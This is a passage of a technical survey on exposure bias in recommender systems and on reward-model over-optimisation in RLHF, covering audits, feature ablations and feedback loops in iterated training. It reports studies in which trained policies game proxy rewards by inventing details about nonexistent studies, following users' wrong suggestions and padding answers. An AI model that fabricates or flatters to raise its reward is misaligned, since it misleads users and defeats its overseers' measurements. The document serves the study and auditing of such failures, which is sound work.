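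Suppose 1,000 people use a music service and rate every song they hear. Song A would please 30% of them and song B 60%. Advertising brings A to 500 people regardless of their taste, while B reaches only 100. A collects 150 positive ratings and B collects 60, although B is the better recommendation for a typical listener who has heard neither. The average rating correctly ranks B above A, because 30% of A's listeners liked it and 60% of B's did. Now suppose people instead hear about songs from friends who know their taste, so everyone discovers half of the songs they would like and a tenth of the rest. A then has 150 positive ratings and B has 300, so popularity also ranks B above A.

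Cañamares and Castells prove general versions of both cases. If the chance of a rating depends only on whether the person likes the item, popularity gives the best ranking that ignores individual taste. If the chance varies with the item but not with whether the person likes it, the average rating gives the best such ranking. Popularity can then range from nearly as good to no better than a random ranking, depending on how unevenly people discover items.

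Standard tests hide this difference. Researchers usually hold back some of the recorded ratings and count a recommendation as correct if the person rated that item positively. But the same uneven discovery affects the held-back ratings, so a system can score well partly by predicting which items people came across.

To get around this, Cañamares and Castells drew about 1,000 tracks at random from the streaming service Deezer. They gave each of roughly 1,000 paid participants about 100 of these tracks, also chosen at random, and asked whether they liked each track and whether they already knew it. When they used only the tracks people already knew, as an ordinary test would, recommending by popularity looked much better than recommending at random. When they used all the answers, the top recommendation by popularity was slightly less likely to please the listener than a random track, and the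 difference was statistically significant. Recommending by average rating did better than recommending by popularity. The study shows that a standard test can get the direction wrong, though one music dataset can't show how often this happens.

Comparing different scores takes little effort, and a conflict between them can be a warning. *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues, 2020) found that measures of successful recommendations favour popular items, while measures of unwelcome recommendations penalise them. This makes sense because a widely known item collects more likes and more dislikes. The chatbot's closing question in the earlier example also received both the most thumbs-up and the most thumbs-down.

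Readers can rate a feature of a text only once the model has generated it, just as users can rate an item only once they have discovered it. A count of thumbs-up is therefore good evidence of a feature's quality only if the model tends to use that feature where readers would like it. Comparisons between two answers do not depend in this way on how often a feature appears, but they have the same testing problem. A reward model can predict held-out comparisons accurately and still have learned the judges' biases, because the test data contains the same biases.

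### Measuring quality separately

The most direct check is to measure quality with a method not used in training. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts before and after optimisation, then has people or a gold reward model compare them. If the proxy reward has risen but the separate measure has not, the policy is over-optimised, regardless of how any particular feature has changed.

Human judgement is expensive. Participants in the experiments for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* earned $1 for comparing two answers and explaining their choice. At that rate, three judgements on each of 100 pairs would cost about $300 before any platform fees. The instructions also matter, since people's considered preferences can differ from their immediate reactions, as they did for political tweets on Twitter. An AI judge is much cheaper. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2,100 calls to Claude Haiku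 5.5, a small Anthropic model, cost 29 cents. However, an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the proxy.

This check can establish that quality has fallen behind, but it does not identify the features responsible.

### Editing one feature at a time

An auditor can isolate a feature by changing it in an existing answer and scoring both versions. A short program can remove bold type, but changing the tone or amount of jargon requires a language model, which will usually change other things as well.

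In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how misleading it can be to compare a text with its rewritten version. They took film reviews and added misspellings only to those that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews so that those beginning with a vowel began with a consonant, and vice versa. One misspelled review that began with a vowel had a reward of −7.6, and its rewritten version had a reward of −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, which made the reward model appear to penalise opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions, both correctly spelled, correctly shows that the opening vowel had no effect.

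In the full experiment, this double rewrite gave estimates near zero however many misspellings the researchers added. Estimates from a single rewrite, or from a simple comparison of average scores, became less accurate as misspellings increased. The double rewrite relies on the language model making similar unwanted changes in both directions, and on those changes affecting the reward independently of the feature. The first condition may not hold for length, because the model can add padding when it lengthens a text and drop useful content when it shortens one. Rewriting about 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60.

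On several leading public reward models, the estimated effects of length were much larger with the simple comparison than with the double rewrite. Some of what looks like length bias may therefore be a preference for other qualities that longer answers tend to have. An auditor also has to choose which edit to measure, because adding a list to plain prose can change the reward by a different amount than removing an existing list. If training turned prose into lists, the relevant effect is that of adding them.

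### Comparing the model's preferences with people's

*Reward Bias Substitution* gathers evidence that superficial features usually carry some information about quality, so a reward model that scores lists more highly isn't necessarily wrong. The auditor needs to know whether the model gives a feature more weight than people do.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured this for length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o used double rewriting to produce 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair containing more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid participants, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because many questions required specialist knowledge. Four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three commercial language models evaluated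 the same pairs.

The reward models chose the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people chose it in 34%. For jargon the figures were 48% and 21%. For lists, both the reward models and people chose the more structured version about 90% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

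Whether a reward model appears to amplify a human preference depends on which human judgements the auditor compares it with. In 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, an answer with a list beat an answer without one 65.5% of the time. The reward models favoured lists more strongly than that, but their preference matched the fresh human judgements. The pattern for jargon was the opposite. Jargon won 54.4% of the time in the training data, fairly close to the reward models' 48%, but the fresh judges rejected it in about four pairs out of five. One explanation is that jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, whereas it added nothing in the rewritten pairs. The reward models may have learned the training data fairly well and still overvalued jargon itself.

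The researchers also counted how often a model disagreed with the human majority on individual pairs, which can happen often even when overall rates are similar. When the two versions differed in how much they agreed with the user, reward models chose the more agreeable one slightly less often than people did, but their choice differed from the majority's 41% of the time.

But some of this disagreement is noise. In the study, a unanimous human vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Average agreement was 74% for the pairs about agreeing with the user and 72% for the pairs about length. Three people choosing between two answers at random would average 75%, so the majority verdict on any one of those pairs is weak evidence. The overall rates are more reliable, since people chose the longer version 34% of the time and random voting would have given about 50%.

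The commercial language models chose the more agreeable version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. An auditor should be wary of using an AI judge to decide whether a policy flatters its users too much.

Correcting a feature that the reward model does not overvalue may make matters worse. The researchers retrained the reward models on examples in which the answer with more of a feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. It rose by about 4 to 5 points for lists and for agreement with the user, which the original models had not favoured more than people did. Those two increases were within the margin of error, but the correction brought no benefit for either feature.

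An auditor can do a version of this check with less work by using existing votes. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes 1,000 pairs of answers from LMArena's votes. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted, but the voter preferred the shorter one. The texts are natural, although they also differ in content. Because every pair has the same outcome, a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score. To compare how often the model and people choose the longer answer, an auditor would have to add the pairs in which voters preferred the longer one.

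### How much of the reward gain is real

The Qwen and Llama training runs in the same study by Wang and colleagues provide the closest existing feature-by-feature measurement of over-optimisation. The Qwen policy had 1.7 billion parameters and the Llama policy 1 billion. Each of the four combinations of policy and proxy ran three times for 600 steps with a KL penalty.

The gold reward was the average of two larger Skywork reward models, each with 8 billion parameters. The same two models labelled the winner in every comparison used to train the proxies. The Qwen proxy learned faster, so it got only 3,000 comparisons while the Llama proxy got 20,000. After training, both predicted 79.8% of held-out comparisons correctly. Any difference in what the two proxies rewarded therefore did not come from different labelling models or different overall accuracy.

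Wang and colleagues put both rewards on a common scale, with one unit equal to the standard deviation of scores on the untrained policies' answers. They call the proxy reward minus the gold reward "rent", an economic term for income that someone collects without creating value. With $\Delta z_p$ for the rise in proxy reward and $\Delta z_g$ for the rise in gold reward, their capture index is

$$\text{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

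If the proxy reward rises by 2 units and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the proxy gain is not matched by a gain in the gold reward. An index of 0 means the two rewards rose equally, 1 means the gold reward did not change, and anything above 1 means the gold reward fell. The researchers calculated the index only for proxy gains of at least 0.25 units, because the ratio is unstable when the gain is small.

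| Policy and proxy | Proxy gain without gold backing | Share of that due to formatting | Share due to eight removable features together | Share associated with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 41% | 35% | 30% | 22% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 43% | At most 4% | 6% | 30% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 61% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 66% | At most 4% | 9% | 22% |

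In one run with the Qwen policy and proxy, the gold reward rose until step 370 and then stayed flat. The capture index, measured from the start of training, was 0.07 at step 50 and only 0.39 at step 600, even though nearly all of the proxy gain after step 370 came without a matching gain in gold reward. An auditor would find over-optimisation sooner by calculating the index between successive checkpoints.

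In the main runs, the gold reward fell from its peak by only about 0.1 units at most, and the researchers credit the KL penalty for this. AI judges preferred the trained Qwen policy's answers to the untrained policy's about two-thirds of the time, so an over-optimised policy can still be better than the one it started from.

An index above 0 can also arise without any favoured feature. The proxies' scores correlated with the gold scores at about 0.71. If the proxies' errors were random and the relationship linear, selecting answers with a proxy reward 1 unit higher would raise the gold reward by only 0.71, giving an index of 0.29. This is a rough benchmark, but it fits the best-of-n results, where the index was between 0.24 and 0.37 at a KL divergence of 4. Auditors should compare the index with the value that random error alone would produce before looking for a bias to explain it.

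### Which features account for the gap

Wang and colleagues looked for candidate features in pairs of answers to the same prompt that had nearly equal gold rewards but very different proxy rewards. They used Google's Gemma 4 model to describe how the answers in 228 such pairs differed. The answers with higher proxy rewards tended to contain more formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of outside resources and disclaimers. An earlier pilot that did not match answers on gold reward had mostly found differences in quality.

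The researchers then wrote programs to remove eight features, one at a time, without changing the remaining wording. The features were formatting, summaries, resource lists, disclaimers, repeated sentences, stock phrases, restatements of the prompt and the model's comments on its own answer. A feature's share is how much removing it narrows the gap between proxy and gold reward, divided by how much that gap grew during training.

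Formatting had a large share when the policy and proxy were both Qwen models but almost none under the Llama proxy, where resource lists had a share of about 5%. A list of features that reward models are known to overvalue is therefore a poor substitute for testing the reward model in use.

Removing all eight features from the Qwen policy's answers explained 30% of the gap, less than removing formatting alone, because some removals widened it. Removing closing summaries widened the gap in most combinations, since summaries added more to the gold reward than to the proxy reward. Yet in the earlier descriptions, 91% of mentions of a summary placed it in the answer with the higher proxy reward. An auditor who relied only on those descriptions would have blamed summaries for the gap, even though they usually narrowed it.

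The programs hardly changed the length of answers, so the researchers used differences between runs to estimate how length affected the gap between proxy and gold reward. Three runs of the same combination gave answers of different lengths to the same prompt at the same step, and the longer answers tended to have a larger gap. The researchers multiplied this estimated effect by the growth in length during training to get the shares in the table. The largest share was for the Qwen policy with the Llama proxy, whose answers grew from 218 tokens to 847.

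The length shares are correlations, and they overlap with the formatting shares. Even if they could be added to the shares for the eight features, the total would be 52% for the Qwen policy and proxy and 26% to 36% for the other combinations. Around half or more of the gap therefore came from something harder to count than length or those features.

Some of the extra length was useful. When the researchers penalised long answers in the Qwen combination, the average length fell to 152 tokens, well below where it had started, and the policy's win rate against its untrained version dropped from 67% to 60%.

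### Invented details and wrong suggestions

Few of the training prompts tested whether a model would make things up or give in to a mistaken user, so Wang and colleagues wrote separate probes for both.

One set was the 300 questions about nonexistent studies, laws and other things. Among the untrained policies' answers, the Qwen proxy scored those that invented details 0.46 to 0.73 units higher than those that admitted uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them 0.8 to 1.1 units lower. After training against this proxy, the share of answers with invented details rose from 83% to 97% for the Qwen policy and from 95% to 100% for the Llama policy.

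The change would be hard to detect with an exposure audit. The amplification ratio for the Qwen policy is only 97/83, or 1.2, because the share was already close to its maximum. The odds are more informative because they rose from about 5:1 to about 32:1.

When trained against the Llama proxy, the same policy largely stopped inventing details. The amplification ratio for answers without invented details was 83/17, or 4.9. After training, the gold reward favoured honest uncertainty by 0.3 to 0.7 units, about as much as the proxy did, so the proxy was not overvaluing it. The ratio for this harmless change was four times as large as the ratio for the harmful change in the other run.

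The other probe used 300 factual questions. The researchers asked each question alone, with the user suggesting a wrong answer, with the user suggesting the right answer, and with the user doubting the right answer. Responses that followed the wrong suggestion had about the same proxy reward as those that did not, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18 units, but their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 units lower. Both proxies therefore over-rewarded following a wrong suggestion, because they did not penalise it as the gold reward did.

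Training hardly changed this behaviour. Before training, a wrong suggestion raised the share of responses choosing the wrong answer by 57 percentage points for the Qwen policy and 64 for the Llama policy, counting only responses that committed to either the right or the wrong answer. After training, the effect was within 9 points of those figures for every combination of policy and proxy, though the estimate for the Llama policy with the Llama proxy is very uncertain because few of its responses committed to an answer.

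The covariance formula predicts this result, since optimisation depends on differences in proxy reward and there were almost none. The result counts against a broader claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that optimisation pushes policies towards faults the reward does not detect, because high scores are easier to get there. Here neither proxy detected the fault, and it did not spread. A reward model that scored agreement more highly could still amplify the fault.

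The measured rate of following wrong suggestions also depends on the denominator. Policies trained against the Llama proxy avoided most factual questions, so the share of *all* their responses that followed a wrong suggestion probably fell. An auditor counting features would record an improvement, even though the Qwen policy was about as suggestible as before when it did answer. The share of plain questions answered correctly fell from 41% to 21% for the Qwen policy and from 35% to 2% for the Llama policy. The average gold reward stayed flat despite this decline, so auditors should calculate it separately for different kinds of prompt.

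### How far to trust these measurements

The policies and proxies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and all the prompts were in English. The researchers kept only the final checkpoint of each run, so the probes cannot show when the behaviour changed. Larger models may exploit different features, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for them.

The gold rewards are also models and have their own faults. *One Bias After Another* tested the same two Skywork models and found that the Qwen-based model favoured users' wrong suggestions about a quarter of the time, and the Llama-based model 31% of the time. Both also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt. The gold reward therefore probably scores wrong suggestions too highly, and perhaps invented details too. If so, the true gaps are larger than the measured ones.

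For length, the error may be in the opposite direction. In the same tests, several newer reward models, including the Llama-based Skywork model, had been overcorrected for length bias. They were less likely to prefer a correct solution to a school mathematics problem over a wrong one when the correct solution was wordy. Some of the gap associated with length could come from this bias in the gold reward.

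Wang and colleagues checked the gold reward against two versions of Gemma 4, which agreed with it on 85% and 86% of pairs, and against Claude Haiku 5.5, which agreed on 87% of the pairs it decided. This agreement makes errors specific to the Skywork models less likely, but not errors that language models share. The comparison used no human preferences, so the capture index measures how far a small reward model departs from larger ones.

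### What an exposure audit can see

Let $d_p$ be the average difference in proxy reward between answers with and without a feature on the same prompts, and let $d_g$ be the same difference in gold reward. Under light optimisation, the feature becomes more common if $d_p > 0$. It is over-rewarded if $d_p > d_g$, meaning that it adds more to the proxy reward than to the gold reward. Either condition can hold without the other, so there are four cases.

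| | Overpaid | Not overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | Invented details under the Qwen proxy. The ratio is above 1 and correctly points to a fault. | Honest uncertainty under the Llama proxy. The ratio is far above 1, but there is no fault. |
| Not amplified | Following a user's wrong suggestion. The ratio is near 1 and the audit misses the fault. | A feature with no effect on either reward, such as opening with a vowel. The ratio is near 1, correctly. |

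An exposure audit can only place a feature in a row of the table. To find the column, the auditor needs a gold reward or human judgement. The audit can help decide which features to check first. If 5 of 40 features have clearly risen, it makes sense to start by comparing the reward model's scores with people's judgements on those 5. People might value lists as highly as the reward model scores them, in which case there is nothing to correct.

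Exposure counts will not flag the faults in the bottom-left cell, so an auditor has to decide in advance which faults would matter most, such as false claims or agreement with a mistaken user, and test for them whatever their ratios. These faults were often present before optimisation began. The untrained Qwen policy invented details in 83% of the probes, so a ratio of 1 would still have left a policy that invents details in most of them.

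## How the feedback loop of a platform differs from that of a training pipeline

An audit of one round of training can miss a bias that grows from round to round. Platforms and AI developers both train repeatedly on data that their own systems helped to produce, and each round can enlarge an earlier bias or correct it. Popularity bias usually grows on a platform, but a language model's bias may not, because people judge its outputs under different conditions and developers often go back to an earlier model before training again.

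### How popularity grows on a platform

In a platform's feedback loop, the recommender shows each visitor a few items, the visitor clicks some of them, the platform adds the clicks to its log, and engineers retrain the recommender on the log. Most such logs contain no dislikes. *Recommender Systems* explains that an entry is usually either a 1, for an observed interaction, or missing. A film that nobody saw on the home page therefore looks the same in the log as one that everybody saw and ignored.

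Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Popularity Bias*, identify three sources of bias in this loop:

- **Unequal audiences.** More people would enjoy some films than others, even if everyone saw every film.
- **Model bias.** A recommender tends to rank an item with many clicks above one with few, even for a user who would like both equally.
- **The closed loop.** Clicks on one model's recommendations become training data for the next model, so bias can accumulate.

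The researchers studied these sources in a simulation with 1,000 users and 3,406 films, based on MovieLens ratings. An algorithm filled in the missing ratings, so they knew which films each simulated user would like. On each visit, a user received 20 recommendations and was less likely to look at those further down the list. The simulation ran for 40,000 visits, and the system retrained after every 50.

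The study measured bias by dividing each film's clicks by its audience size, meaning the number of users who would like it, and then computing a Gini index with the films ordered by audience size. The index is positive when films with large audiences reach a larger fraction of their audience, and negative when films with small audiences do. Unlike a Gini index of exposure counts, it therefore shows which films benefit.

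A standard recommender's bias rose quickly and stayed almost as high as that of a system that ranked films only by clicks. The popularity ranking did badly even on clicks, eventually collecting fewer than random recommendations.

The researchers then broke the loop by training the recommender only on clicks from random recommendations. Bias still grew, but much more slowly, which suggests that the loop makes bias worse. The size of the loop's effect is uncertain because the recommender outside the loop also had far less training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that bias first rises with the amount of data and later falls, so some of the difference may come from the smaller dataset.

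### Two equally good songs

A loop can also create a popular item where there was no difference in quality. Suppose listeners like two songs equally, but song A happens to get 55% of the first clicks. The platform gives each song exposure in proportion to the square of its click share, and listeners click whatever they see at the same rate. If *s* is song A's share in one round, its share in the next is

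$$s' = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$$

Song A's share of the clicks goes from 55% to 60%, then 69%, then 83%, because each round squares the odds between the songs. After two more rounds, its share is 99.8%.

Squaring click share represents a ranking that exaggerates small differences, as when a platform puts the leading song at the top of the page. Song A would stay at 55%, apart from chance, if exposure were proportional to click share, and would fall back towards 50% if exposure followed the square root. How fast song A's share grows also depends on how long the platform keeps its data. The calculation above uses only the latest clicks, but if the log keeps all of them and gains the same number each round, song A's share of the log rises only to 57%, 60% and 62%.

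The two songs have the same number of clicks per showing throughout, so a platform that records what it showed as well as what people clicked can discover that they are equally good. Zhu's group used a version of this idea, lowering an item's predicted appeal for users who had repeatedly ignored it. In their simulation, this reduced bias and increased total clicks.

The loop also distorts the base rate against which an auditor measures exposure. Dividing song A's exposure by its click share in the previous round gives ratios of 1.09, 1.15 and 1.21 over the first three rounds. The ratio then falls to 1.15 and 1.04 because song A has almost no share left to gain, so the platform appears to be improving just as song A takes over. The ratio rises from 1.2 to 2.0 if the auditor divides instead by the 50% share that the songs' quality would justify.

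Braun, Bhaumik and Dey (2024), in *Metrics for Popularity Bias in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, propose recalculating popularity lift after every simulated round of recommendations. This improves on a single measurement, but their procedure adds the recommended items to users' profiles and uses the enlarged profiles as the next baseline, so an auditor should also keep the original profiles as a fixed baseline.

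### Evidence from simulated users

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) examined whether users lose anything when a platform's loop concentrates their choices. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, who chose items according to what they expected to enjoy and how high each item appeared in a list. The researchers trained some recommenders once and retrained others at every step. According to *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool that reproduces the study's design, the relevant comparison is with recommendations that match each user's tastes as well as possible.

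More rounds of retraining made users' choices more alike without making them more satisfying. Users who benefited less from the system tended to be those whose choices had become most like other people's. Since users' tastes didn't change, the increasing similarity came from what the system showed them.

Recommendations can become more concentrated even when users have no preference for popular items. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulates 50 rounds in which each user picks one item at random from a list of 30. Concentration increased over time under nearly every algorithm, but popularity bias varied widely. BPRMF, a matrix-factorisation method, strongly reinforced popularity, while iALS, another such method, recommended items with low average popularity and eventually had the highest accuracy.

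The researchers also report that the average popularity of recommended items grew faster than it would under random recommendations. This is weak evidence of concentration, because raw counts grow with the log. On their Epinions dataset, 50 rounds of new ratings made the log about 2.4 times as large, so an item that kept the same share of ratings would have about 2.4 times as many. The Gini index isn't inflated by the log's growth, so it is better evidence that recommendations became more concentrated.

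### Evidence from real listeners

Simulations depend on assumptions about how people choose. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested real listeners in the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006 as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 participants. Some participants chose without knowing what other people had chosen. Others were in one of eight separate groups and could see how many times their own group had downloaded each song.

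Every group began with the same songs and no downloads, so differences in quality could not explain why a song succeeded in one group and failed in another. Visible download counts made the most successful songs more dominant and harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the website also listed the songs in order of downloads. Quality still had some influence, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish at almost any rank.

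The feedback loop in this experiment came from listeners responding to other people's choices. No algorithm learned from the downloads. A platform that displays play counts and also trains its recommender on clicks has both kinds of loop.

### What stays fixed during a training run

During a typical RLHF run, developers keep the reward model frozen, so the policy's outputs do not change the scores.

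This removes the mechanism that separated the two songs. If two answers have the same score, the reweighting formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. A policy that splits 55% to 45% between them will keep that split after optimisation, because the more common answer gets no bonus for being common. Real training is noisier than the formula, and habits can spread from other prompts, but neither effect systematically favours the answer that was more common to begin with.

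Comparisons protect the preference data from popularity bias because raters see both answers, even if the policy writes one kind more often. Raters normally don't see other people's votes, so they aren't subject to the social influence that Music Lab measured.

Comparing answers side by side only partly protects against exposure bias. Krause and Oosterhuis distinguish two forms of this bias. A system may show some items more often than others, or it may show some items alongside weaker alternatives. Side-by-side comparison deals with unequal frequency, but a feature can still look good because it tends to appear opposite poor answers. This could happen if a newer model uses more lists and raters mostly compare its answers with those of an older, weaker model.

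A frozen reward model can amplify a bias even without a feedback loop. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes this for systematic shifts in raters' judgements. If the reference policy is also fixed, the KL penalty limits how far the bias can grow. A platform that keeps retraining may have no such limit until one item fills every slot.

### When the pipeline becomes a loop

Developers seldom stop after one training run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process in which preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models all change. The results of one run can feed back into later training in several ways.

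Developers may collect new comparisons from the latest policy, in which case that policy determines which features raters can judge. They may also turn users' reactions into a reward, as OpenAI and Meta have done, which brings back the problem that frequent features collect more reactions. They may also use the newly trained policy as the reference policy for the next round.

In the earlier example, 10% of answers had a certain feature, and optimisation multiplied its odds by 1.5, raising the share to 14% after one round. If the developer resets the reference after each round and repeats the optimisation with the same reward model and penalty, the share reaches 20% after two rounds, 27% after three and more than half by the sixth. If the developer keeps the original reference, the share stays at 14% because every round has the same optimum.

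The multiplier stays at exactly 1.5 only if all answers with the feature share one score and all answers without it share another. More generally, each reset multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so *t* rounds have the same effect as one round with the penalty weight β divided by *t*. Three rounds with a large penalty can therefore change the model as much as one round with a penalty a third as large, even though the developer never changed the penalty.

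A reset also hides this movement from the usual measurements. The amplification ratios for the three rounds, each measured against the latest reference, are 1.43, 1.40 and 1.36, which looks like a slowly fading effect, but the ratio against the original policy is 2.7. Adding up the KL divergences of the rounds also understates the change. For this feature alone, they are 0.009, 0.012 and 0.015, a total of about 0.04, but the final policy's divergence from the original is 0.12.

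Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this example in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then put it through repeated rounds of DPO. In each round, they treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected.

When each round continued from the latest model and used it as the reference, the two traits generally grew or persisted, and in some runs reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, they mostly did not grow, and in the one configuration where they did, the growth stopped after the second round. This fits the difference between 27% and 14%, although the researchers changed the starting point and the reference together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also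 built in a constant preference for newer answers, which real users may not have.

Training models on documents written by their predecessors, with no preference step, amplified the trait in only 12 of 270 runs. Each round restarted from the original model, which may also have limited the amplification.

### Retraining on the outputs people choose

Some loops have no explicit reward model. An image service might show a user several pictures, let the user pick one, and train its next model on the pictures users chose. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that the user chooses among *K* outputs according to the multinomial logit model and that the next generator learns the distribution of chosen outputs perfectly.

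Each round can multiply an output's probability by at most *K*, the same limit that applies to best-of-n. As *K* becomes very large, *t* rounds have the same effect as one RLHF run with β equal to 1/*t*, even though nobody trained a reward model or chose a penalty. For example, ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1.

The average of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. If all outputs have equal reward, the variance is zero and their shares stay the same, as they do in a single RLHF run. If rewards differ, the process eventually leaves only the outputs with the highest reward.

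A feature can spread even when nobody selects for it. In one experiment, Ferbach's team trained an image generator on ten classes, such as planes and cats, and selected images by how confidently a classifier could identify them. The team did not select for any particular class, but the classifier's confidence varied between classes, and the classes' shares became increasingly unequal. An auditor who finds a feature becoming more common should therefore check what else the selected outputs have in common.

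Mixing in data from outside the loop limits the drift. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose. The KL divergence from the original data provably stays bounded if outputs chosen by users make up less than 1/*K* of the training data, where *K* is the number of candidates per choice. With two candidates per choice and chosen outputs making up one-third of the data, the KL divergence is at most 0.69.

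The same remedy works in the 10% example. Suppose a developer takes half of each training set from the original policy and half from chosen outputs, whose odds of having the feature are 1.5 times the current model's. The share of the model's outputs with the feature then settles at about 16%. An auditor therefore needs to know how much of each round's data came from outside the loop.

### When another round corrects the reward model

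New comparisons can also reduce over-optimisation. If a policy has learned to exploit a mistake in the reward model, raters can mark down its new answers, and the next reward model can learn from those judgements. This kind of correction is less likely with a platform's log, because the log records clicks on popular items but often omits the times people ignored them.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion in place of human raters. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model selected the better one, and they trained a new proxy before optimising again.

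The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank over successive rounds. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at that divergence when each round restarted from the original fine-tuned policy. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every method.

Training the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, perhaps partly because the dataset was larger. But proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so fresh answers from the current policy were useful in themselves.

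The starting policy also mattered, and restarting from the original fine-tuned policy was the most reliable method. When the researchers continued from the last policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming less varied. A better reward model helps little if the policy rarely produces the alternatives that would score well.

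These results come from small models, and the gold model both labelled the data and measured success. Repeated rounds can remove the proxy's errors in copying raters, but not biases that the raters share.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe conditions under which retraining a reward model could make its errors worse. A policy's answers determine the data for the next reward model, but standard training ignores this influence and optimises only the current reward. In their analysis, the policy can exploit an error and then produce data that reinforces it. They propose a penalty that accounts for an answer's effect on the next reward model, and report that it prevented the problem in tests on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

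Their theory does not contradict the experiment by Wolf's group, because each reward model in the theory fits only the current policy's answers, whereas the best method in the experiment also kept the older comparisons. Gauthier's team also found that, in small neural networks, the collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent people's real preferences. An auditor can't assume that another round will help, and should compare the old and new reward models on the same fresh answers, using a gold reward or human judgement as the standard.

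### When users' tastes change

All these pipeline experiments hold people's preferences fixed. If users come to prefer whatever style they see most often, equal rewards no longer protect against drift. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* by moving users' preferences slightly towards the model's average output after each round.

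Suppose users initially value two writing styles equally, but one makes up 55% of answers. In this model, exposure pulls users towards valuing the styles at 0.55 and 0.45. The common style now has a higher reward, so people choose it more often, the next model produces more of it, and users come to value it even more. The early lead can become permanent, much as it did for song A.

The evidence for such lock-in is limited. The researchers prove that it happens only when one output already dominates. For styles with no features in common, the leading style would have to make up more than 87.5% of answers. In their main experiment, planes rose from about 10% of generated images to over 95% in 20 rounds, but the simulated users began with a strong preference for planes. Those preferences moved only 1% of the way in each round, so a fixed preference would probably have produced nearly the same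 result.

Fresh outside data again prevented the collapse. When 90% of each training set came from the original images, the classes stayed close to equal whether users initially preferred planes or cats. In practice, this means an audit of a deployed language model should repeat some comparisons with people who have used the model very little. If regular users like a feature much more than newcomers do, the model may have shaped their taste, although people who already liked the feature may also be more likely to become regular users.

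### Loops without any choice or reward

Model outputs can also return as training data without anyone selecting them. For example, a photo service might suggest tags that users post online, and its developer might later train the next model on those posts. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) shows that the effect of this feedback depends on whether the model reproduces the proportions in its training data.

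In one example, nothing in a set of photographs distinguishes doctors from nurses, and two-thirds of the people are nurses. A model that always gives the most likely label will call everyone a nurse, so the next dataset will contain an even higher proportion of nurses. A model that gives each label in proportion to its frequency will preserve the original two-thirds.

Let δ be the largest gap between a feature's share in the training data and its share in the model's outputs. If each round adds *m* examples from people and *k* from the model, and δ does not grow as the dataset does, the total bias can never exceed

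$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit is 2δ when half of the new data comes from the model and 5δ when 80% does. In the 80% case, a gap of 2 percentage points could grow to at most 10.

The limit is useful only when the initial gap is small. In one experiment, about 70% of the people in certain categories of photographs were women, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For a classifier of everyday images with a much smaller initial gap, the bias grew by less than 1 percentage point over 90 rounds.

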